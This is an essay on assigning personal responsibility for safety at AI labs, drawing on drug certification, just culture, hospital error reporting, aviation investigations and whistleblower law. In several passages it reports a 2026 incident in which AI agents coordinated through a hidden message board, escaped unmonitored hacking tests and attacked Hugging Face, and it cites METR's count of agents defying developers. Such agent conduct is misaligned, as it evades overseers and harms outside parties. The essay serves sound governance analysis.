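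Qualified Persons rely on records, and sometimes on colleagues at other sites, rather than repeating every test themselves, but they must know in detail the steps they are signing for. They certify only that a batch matches the drug's licence, because regulators decided whether the drug was safe enough when they licensed it. No regulator has approved a specification for an AI model, so somebody who certified a model as safe would be vouching for more than anyone can check. They could still certify that the company had run the tests it promised and that the results were within its published limits, and they could state which dangers the tests had not covered.

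Laboratories that test the safety of chemicals and drugs use a different role, the study director. American rules from 1978, introduced after some laboratories were found to have produced unreliable and even invented results, make this one scientist the "single point of study control". The study director approves a written plan before work starts, makes sure staff record any departure from it, and signs the final report. Staff who take no part in the study inspect it and report to the laboratory's managers.

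This is the better model for testing an AI system. A study director for OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 would have signed a plan stating whether monitors were on, how long the agents could run and what staff should do if agents started talking to each other. Somebody would have had to write down that the tests would run unmonitored and give a reason, and others could have questioned that decision before the tests began, though the signature alone would not have stopped the attack.

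### What the AI rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to the British regime. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter promises to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level. Executives who run risky activities, such as the head of research, are responsible for the risks those activities create. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and must not run those activities. A board or similar body oversees both, and auditors check the arrangements. The company must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for these duties. But the code gives none of these people a veto like the Qualified Person's, and fines under the Act fall on the company.

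California's transparency act, SB 53, requires less. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that make sure staff follow it. The framework must also cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The company can decide whether to name anyone. The law singles out employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, but it protects them from retaliation rather than making them liable.

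New York's legislature went a little further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that required large developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. Its penalties, like California's, apply to the developer. None of the three sets of rules lets a regulator fine a named AI safety officer as the PRA fined Abarca.

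### Officers and committees in the labs

The labs have created some roles of their own. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk, for example, creates a Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive had to approve important decisions about training and releasing models, and the officer had to tell the board about serious breaches of the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, took over the role that month. A founder has authority and is likely to be well informed, but an officer who also leads scientific work may end up checking their own decisions. The EU code tries to prevent this by separating the two jobs.

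Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse it. Google DeepMind relies mainly on councils of senior staff, including an AGI Safety Council led by the co-founder Shane Legg. Councils can bring more expertise to a decision than one officer, but they can also recreate the problem of many hands.

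After the July attack, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause or end an activity when a model misbehaves, and who may isolate systems, contain the problem, notify outsiders and approve a return to normal. It will also define which behaviour staff must escalate, such as agents coordinating across separate runs without permission. This would cover the message board that staff saw in May. Staff called in for the most severe alerts can now end an experiment, and the company is working on ways to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

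These fixes are sensible, but in its published plan OpenAI says only that it will specify which teams must take part in a response. It does not say which post will hold each power. If three teams can approve a restart together, an investigator may again be unable to identify any one person who approved it.

### A map for one run and one release

*What's my role?* offers a way to map responsibilities before an accident. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) link each person to the decisions, actions and omissions they are responsible for, and to the resources they need. They then look for faults, such as a duty that belongs to nobody, belongs to two people, or has not been communicated. They accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety, so a map should cover only the main ones.

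The table is a sketch for a hypothetical lab and does not describe any company's actual arrangements.

| Decision | Named person | What must reach them | What they can do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the training run | Head of research | Known faults in the tasks and graders | Refuse to start |
| Keep the run going | Run director | Monitor alerts and reports from staff | Pause the run |
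| Connect sandboxes to other systems | Infrastructure owner | Security tests and odd behaviour on shared servers | Cut the connection |
| Restart after an incident | Head of security | The whole history of the incident, including earlier alerts | Refuse the restart |
| Certify the evidence for release | Release certifier | Full test results and a list of what the tests missed | Withhold the certificate |
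| Release the model | Chief executive | The certificate and any written objections | Refuse, but not release without the certificate |
| Keep the model on sale | Head of monitoring | Complaints and incident reports | Withdraw the model |

The last column is the most important. If the lab appoints a run director but requires the head of research to agree to any pause, the map has the wrong name in that row, because the head of research decides whether the run continues. The responders at OpenAI in June 2026 may have been in a similar position. A lab can test whether the run director has the authority to pause a run by asking them to pause an ordinary one at an unannounced time. If the run is still going an hour later, they don't have that authority.

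A powerful officer may also lack information, as the leaders of OpenAI's July response did. The map's lists of what must reach each person solve this only if the lab organises reports by shared system as well as by project. The agents that staff saw using the message board in May were in training, and the ones that set off the alert in June were in a test. If staff had reported each event only to the director of that run, each director would have known about only one event. The infrastructure owner would have connected the two only if reports about the shared server from every run went to that post. The head of security also needs both reports before deciding on a restart.

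Too much information can be as bad as too little. A run director who gets every alert from millions of model runs will miss the important ones, so the lab also needs to name someone to decide which alerts to pass on.

The third danger is that naming someone in advance creates a scapegoat. Suppose the release certifier asks for two more weeks of testing, the chief executive refuses, and the certifier signs to keep the job. If the model then harms someone, the company can point to the signature. The certifier can end up in a moral crumple zone, or what Ryan and colleagues call a "liability sink", as easily as a safety driver can. The lab should therefore record each refusal in writing and make whoever refused responsible for the risk that remains. It should also check that the responsibility map includes whoever sets each person's budget and deadline, because without them it is mainly a list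 of people to blame.

These safeguards don't remove all blame from the certifier, who could still have withheld the certificate. Abarca could also have told TSB's board that he did not know whether the supplier was ready.

### Names or companies

One argument for leaving duties with the company is that it sets the budget, hires the staff and can compensate victims. It is also an easier target for regulators. Hickman (2023) points out that the FCA gets better value from pursuing companies, which have more money than individuals and are less likely to take it personally. A company's general duty also covers dangers that nobody thought of. OpenAI's staff could hardly have made anyone responsible for agents' message boards in April 2026, before they knew that agents would build one.

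A named person can be less reliable than a group. Suppose five engineers share a check and each skips it half the time. If their decisions are independent, all five skip it only about 3% of the time, so a single named engineer who forgets one time in ten would do worse. But if they all skip it on the same occasions, the check would fail half the time, and the named engineer would do much better. Naming people is most useful where colleagues rely on one another to do the check. The company should still keep a second check.

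The two approaches can work together, and most of the people the PRA consulted thought individual and board responsibility supported each other. But a company might use the named person as a defence, as Tesco used its shop manager. Lawmakers could prevent that by keeping the company fully liable, whoever is listed on the map. The named person should answer only for decisions they had the power and information to make differently.

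On that basis, an AI lab should name perhaps ten people rather than a thousand. The British regime is moving in this direction, and its strongest evidence concerns clear duties for senior people. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, still thought that inconsistent messages and half-hearted enforcement were holding the regime back, and a lab that draws up its own map of responsibilities has no outside enforcement.

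Making a responsible person independent is harder than mapping who is responsible for what. Qualified Persons belong to a recognised profession, and one who loses a job for refusing to sign can take the qualification to another drug company. AI has no such profession. The lab chooses its own safety officer and can replace them, and people outside may never learn that the officer refused to sign unless the refusal breaks a published commitment or somebody leaks it.

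## What does fear of personal blame do to safety culture?

Fear of personal blame encourages people both to take more care and to hide problems. A release certifier who knows that their signature could end up in court can protect themselves by checking the evidence harder and refusing to sign when it is thin, but also by making sure nobody writes down anything awkward. Fear of blame can make people ask questions and refuse unsafe orders, since "I could lose my licence" is an answer that a manager has to respect. It can also make them hide mistakes, avoid putting concerns in writing and avoid tests whose results they would have to act on.

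Which reaction is stronger matters for safety culture, the shared habits that determine how people in an organisation treat danger. Most mistakes harm nobody, so if people report them, an organisation can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. Nearly all the evidence on how blame affects reporting comes from hospitals and aviation, and little of it is strong.

### Error, habit and recklessness

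Just culture is an approach to error that protects people who report honest mistakes and punishes only reckless or deliberate conduct. The British psychologist James Reason popularized it in a 1997 book. Reason thought that punishing every mistake stops people reporting, but that punishing nothing loses the trust of staff, who can see when a colleague is dangerous. To tell the cases apart, he asked whether the person knowingly broke a safety rule and whether the rule was workable. He also used a substitution test, asking whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little.

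Reason's test resembles the reasonable person standard in negligence law, but it compares someone's conduct with what real colleagues would have done. A court can find a whole profession careless, so someone could pass the test and still lose a lawsuit.

The American engineer and lawyer David Marx turned the idea into a guide for hospital managers in 2001. In the version many hospitals now use, managers console someone who made a slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who consciously ignored a serious risk. At an AI lab, an engineer who mistypes a setting and leaves a sandbox connected to the internet has made a slip. A responder who closes every alert from hacking tests unread, because they have always been false, has a risky habit. An evaluator who knows that agents have escaped and switches off the monitor to finish on time is reckless. The response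 depends on the conduct, not the damage, so a slip that causes a disaster gets the same treatment as one that does no harm.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker objects that these lines do not exist in the conduct itself. Managers usually draw them, and usually after the outcome has made an ordinary shortcut look reckless. Dekker would rather ask who was hurt, what they need and who ought to provide it. A company still has to draw a line when it decides whether to keep an evaluator who turned off the monitor. But his objection applies well to AI labs, where the managers judging a shortcut may have set the deadline that encouraged it.

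Software companies have a related practice, the blameless review, which John Allspaw described in 2012 while at the online marketplace Etsy. After a failure, the engineers involved give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, and the company promises not to punish them for it. Under Google's 2016 handbook on running reliable services, reviewers should assume that everyone had good intentions and acted sensibly on the information they had. The review produces a timeline and lists of causes and repairs.

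A review that names no one works well for a website outage, when the company bears most of the loss. It is less satisfying for outsiders who have been harmed, since they have no part in the review and may want to know more than which setting has changed. OpenAI's technical report on the attack on Hugging Face similarly gives dates, causes and repairs but no names.

### Why a good hospital unit may report more mistakes

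In the early 1990s Amy Edmondson, then a doctoral student at Harvard, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. Over six months, investigators collected errors from patients' charts and staff reports, while nurses answered questions about their team and manager. Edmondson expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* reports that detected error rates were higher where staff rated their manager and unit more highly. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

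Edmondson concluded that the units differed in their willingness to report errors as well as in how many they made. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, visited the units and ranked them by openness. The ranking closely matched the error rates. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) describes nurse managers in the open units discussing their own mistakes with staff. In one of the punitive units, a nurse who had made an error said, "I was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad."

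The sample was only eight units, and nobody had an independent count of the errors the nurses actually made. The result also doesn't always hold. A later comparison of 78 nursing units in ten American hospitals found fewer reported medication errors where nurses watched carefully for problems and trusted their manager. Good leadership can raise the number of reported errors by making people more honest, or lower it by preventing errors. An AI lab that discloses many incidents may therefore have worse models than its rivals, or more candid staff.

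*Nurses fearing retaliation don't report medication errors, near misses*, from AONL, the American association of nurse leaders, describes a review of 42 studies published between 1990 and 2023. The main influence on whether nurses reported an error was how they expected managers, colleagues and patients to respond. In *Knowledge and Attitudes Regarding Medication Errors among Nurses*, a survey of 408 nurses in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 53% said they would rather not report an error than be blamed for it, and 45% disagreed.

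These surveys record what people say they would do. The Jeddah nurses gave almost the same pattern of answers about lawsuits, the media, their managers and looking incompetent, so the survey can't separate fear of legal punishment from embarrassment. Silence is also common without any threat of prosecution. According to AONL's *Cultures of silence among health professionals threaten patient safety, study finds*, only 32% of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators said they speak up when they see a colleague doing something potentially harmful, up from 10% in 2005.

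### The nurse who reported her own mistake

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, went to get the sedative Versed for a patient, Charlene Murphey. She couldn't find it in the dispensing cabinet, so she overrode the cabinet's restrictions, searched by the first letters of the name and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the vial's cap, and Murphey died. Vaught reported the mistake immediately. The hospital dismissed her and, according to Fortune (2022), did not itself report the error.

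Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide, but in March 2022 the jury convicted her of the lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide and of abusing an impaired adult. Becker's reports that she received three years' probation. On Marx's scale, searching by the first letters and picking the wrong drug looks like a slip, and overriding the cabinet was a habit that many nurses shared. Missing so many warnings is harder to classify. AORN (2022), the American association of operating-room nurses, quotes one expert who accepted that recklessness deserves punishment but called true recklessness "exceedingly rare".

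Professional bodies predicted that nurses would stop reporting errors. *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses at one hospital in the months after the Vaught verdict. The nurses thought colleagues would now be slower to report, since Vaught had followed the reporting rules and lost her job anyway. Some described managers disciplining or threatening them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses had kept quiet.

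The same interviews contain evidence for the opposite effect. Nurses said they had become more careful about overriding medication cabinets, which was one of Vaught's errors. Some now waited for doctors to put spoken instructions in writing, even if that delayed treatment. The prosecution may therefore have prevented some errors while slowing emergency care. Dekeseredy and colleagues did not count reports or errors, and nurses who volunteered to talk about the case may have been unusually worried by it.

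*Rebuilding trust in just culture* (Paradiso, 2022) reports that nurses already feared individual blame for system failures before the verdict. In an earlier case in Washington State, a nurse killed herself seven months after a fatal dosing error. In a union survey there afterward, half of the nurses thought their employer would hold an error against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report one.

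Pennsylvania is the only state that requires hospitals to report every event that harmed or could have harmed a patient (Patient Safety Learning, 2023), so its data offer a rough check on what nurses did. In 2022, the year of the verdict, hospitals there filed 27.9 reports for every 1,000 days patients spent in them, 5.4% fewer than in 2021, but the rate had also fallen in each of the two years before. By 2025 it had risen to 32.0, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026).

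If the verdict made Pennsylvania's nurses afraid to report, the effect was small or short-lived. This is also weak evidence, since Vaught worked in another state and Pennsylvania requires reporting. Kepner and Jones warn that year-to-year changes may reflect differences in reporting more than in safety.

In March 2024, Kentucky responded to the Vaught case with a law that protects health workers from prosecution for unintentional harm, except in cases such as wilful or malicious conduct. Comparing error reports in Kentucky with those in neighbouring states would test the effect of prosecution far better than interviews do, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

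### When organisations promise not to punish

The best-known evidence that protecting people from punishment increases reporting comes from Danish air traffic control. In 2001 Denmark's parliament passed a law that let aviation staff report incidents confidentially and without punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence or sabotage. Controllers' reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase that large can't be chance, but Denmark also introduced and publicised an easier reporting system at the same time, so the legal protection may not explain all of it. The figures also don't show how many accidents the extra reports prevented.

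In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began investigating errors promptly, telling patients what had happened, apologising, and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the change and found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75.

The Michigan study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in the state during part of the period. A later study by Kachalia's team compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that had not. Claims and costs did not get worse, and some measures improved. Both studies weaken the usual argument for secrecy, that admitting mistakes leads to many more lawsuits. But patients usually know their hospital and may want its care again, while a company whose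 servers an AI agent has attacked has less reason to forgive.

### Does personal exposure make anyone safer?

Nobody appears to have measured whether companies have fewer accidents after a law makes their executives personally liable. The studies of Britain's regime for senior bank managers did not measure this.

The nearest good evidence is about companies. From 2009, the US workplace safety agency issued press releases about large fines. The economist Matthew Johnson found that after a release, other nearby workplaces in the same industry broke fewer safety rules and had fewer injuries. One press release improved compliance about as much as 210 inspections. Public punishment can evidently make people more careful, but these releases named businesses, so they don't show that an individual has to be blamed.

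Doctors are a better guide to personal exposure, since American patients can sue them by name. In a 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues, 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits said they practised defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary tests or avoiding risky patients. Extra testing is not obviously bad in an AI lab, where people are more likely to test too little. The equivalent of avoiding risky patients would be worse, because the most careful people might refuse jobs that expose them to blame, such as approving releases or running hacking tests.

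### "Does not perform to design"

A company can discourage staff from recording danger without punishing anybody. In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation on how to write about problems with its cars. It listed words to avoid, from "deathtrap" and "rolling sarcophagus" to "defect", "safety" and "problem". Staff could write "issue", "condition" or "matter" instead of "problem", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect". The US road safety regulator published the slides in May 2014, when it fined the company $35 million over its late recall of cars with faulty ignition switches.

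Some of this is good advice. "The airbag failed in three of twenty tests" is more useful than "deathtrap", and it is also harder for an opposing lawyer to exploit. But busy readers look for words like "defect" and "safety" to decide which report to open first, and an engineer who can't use those words has to describe a dangerous fault in the same terms as a minor one.

Anton Valukas, who investigated the recall for GM, also found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any. He compared this supposed rule to an urban myth that people nevertheless followed. The missing notes are one reason he struggled to identify who had made the decisions. Engineers had misjudged the stalling years earlier, so the supposed rule can't explain that mistake and at most made it harder to correct.

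### Warnings inside an AI lab

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He called the company's culture "broken". According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care, and that new rules alone would not fix this. He wants AI labs to have layers of backup, as nuclear plants and airports do, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

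OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, as Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reports. It had paused training of its most advanced models until it added safeguards, and had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's safety standards. Both accounts could be accurate, because a company that stops after a public disaster may still hurry in an ordinary week, and Robinson's complaint is about ordinary weeks. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, made a similar complaint when he resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

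Neither man is reported to have blamed fear of punishment. Two employees did email executives about unmonitored tests. The team that saw agents using the message board in May 2026 evidently told somebody or recorded it, since OpenAI published the date. So far the public record describes warnings that failed to change decisions, with little evidence that people were too frightened to give them.

That could change now that lawyers are reading the emails. A written warning proves that somebody knew of a danger. It exposes the recipient and the company to blame but usually helps its author, who is in trouble mainly if they then approved the work anyway. Pressure to stop writing things down is therefore likely to come from managers and lawyers, as it did at General Motors.

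Tests create a similar trap. Suppose an evaluator is considering an optional test with a one in ten chance of revealing a dangerous fault. If it does, the managers will fix the fault half the time and release the model anyway half the time. A model released with the fault has a one in ten chance of causing a $50 million accident. The test is then worth

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 × $50 million = $250,000

to everyone the model might harm. For the evaluator, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the test finds the fault, the managers release the model and the accident follows. If being drawn into the lawsuit would cost the evaluator $100,000 in stress, time and a stalled career, even if they win, the expected cost is $500. An evaluator who skips the test leaves no record and loses nothing.

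Negligence law reduces this problem because people can also be liable for what they should have known. But it is hard to prove that someone should have run an optional test. A lab can easily fix the incentive to skip the test by making it compulsory. Then someone has to explain a missing result, and an evaluator who runs the test is only following instructions.

### What protects a lab employee who speaks up

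In June 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public letter asking for a right to warn the public about dangers. The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) records the OpenAI staff's complaint that secrecy and the pursuit of profit were driving the technology faster than anyone could govern it. The letter asked companies not to enforce agreements that ban criticism, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline for employees, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

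California made some of these ideas law in its transparency act. The act protects staff who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at developers of the most advanced models. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the authorities, or to a manager, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or that it has broken the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

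But the act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An OpenAI engineer who noticed agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 could hardly have claimed to foresee harm on that scale. The engineer might have had to argue instead that the company was breaking its own published safety framework. An infrastructure engineer may not count as someone who assesses or manages such risks. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but mainly for reports of broken laws.

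Whistleblower laws protect people only from retaliation by their employer. Someone who reports a danger they helped create can still be sued or prosecuted, with the report as evidence. The laws therefore do least to encourage reports from the people involved, who often know the most about the danger.

### Investigating without blaming

Aviation deals with this problem by separating safety investigations from legal inquiries. Under the international convention on civil aviation, accident investigators work only to prevent accidents and do not apportion blame. Prosecutors and courts may hold their own inquiry, but they have to gather much of their own evidence. In the United States, a court hearing a claim for damages may not admit the safety board's report of its findings, but it may use facts the investigators collected.

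In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham, England, killing 11 people. The pilot survived and spoke to the accident investigators. When the police asked for the investigators' material, the High Court gave them the cockpit film but not the pilot's statements, because pilots might not speak freely in future if the police could use what they said. Prosecutors took the pilot to trial for manslaughter without the statements, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

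Safety inquiries that are separate from criminal cases also produce lessons sooner. French investigators published their final report on Air France flight 447 in 2012, three years after the crash. Airlines could use it to change their pilot training without waiting for the criminal courts, which did not convict Air France and Airbus until 2026.

Safety investigations are never completely separate from blame. Most readers would see blame in the American safety board's finding about the distracted Uber driver. Bereaved families may also feel that an inquiry that refuses to blame anyone is protecting the guilty. Keeping documents and recordings available to the courts partly answers this complaint, since only what people tell the safety investigators stays protected.

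AI has no such investigator. In July 2026 METR, whose researchers later examined the Hugging Face attack, published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents, and in September its president sent the US Senate written testimony on the subject. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, under the proposal, AI companies would log every incident in which agents seriously defied their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the worst ones more deeply. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. METR had already counted 44 incidents at the major developers.

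The investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. Ideally they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This goes well beyond what OpenAI allowed after July. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a quicker account of the basic facts first.

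METR mainly asks what drove the model's misbehaviour and which part of its training produced it. The answers could clear some employees and implicate others, for example by showing that one badly scored task made no difference. But METR has no power to demand records, and its access depends on the companies' consent. No law protects what an employee says to it. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the state could try to obtain an interviewer's notes, so a sensible lawyer would advise a responder to say as little as possible.

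A public investigator with the legal standing of an aviation safety board would solve that. It could require a lab to preserve and hand over its records, and courts could still see the original logs and emails. What staff told the investigators would stay out of lawsuits and prosecutions, except perhaps where it revealed deliberate harm. The logs already show what the agents did at each step, so the protected interviews would cover what logs can't show, such as whether the on-call responders of 27 June believed they were allowed to stop the test.
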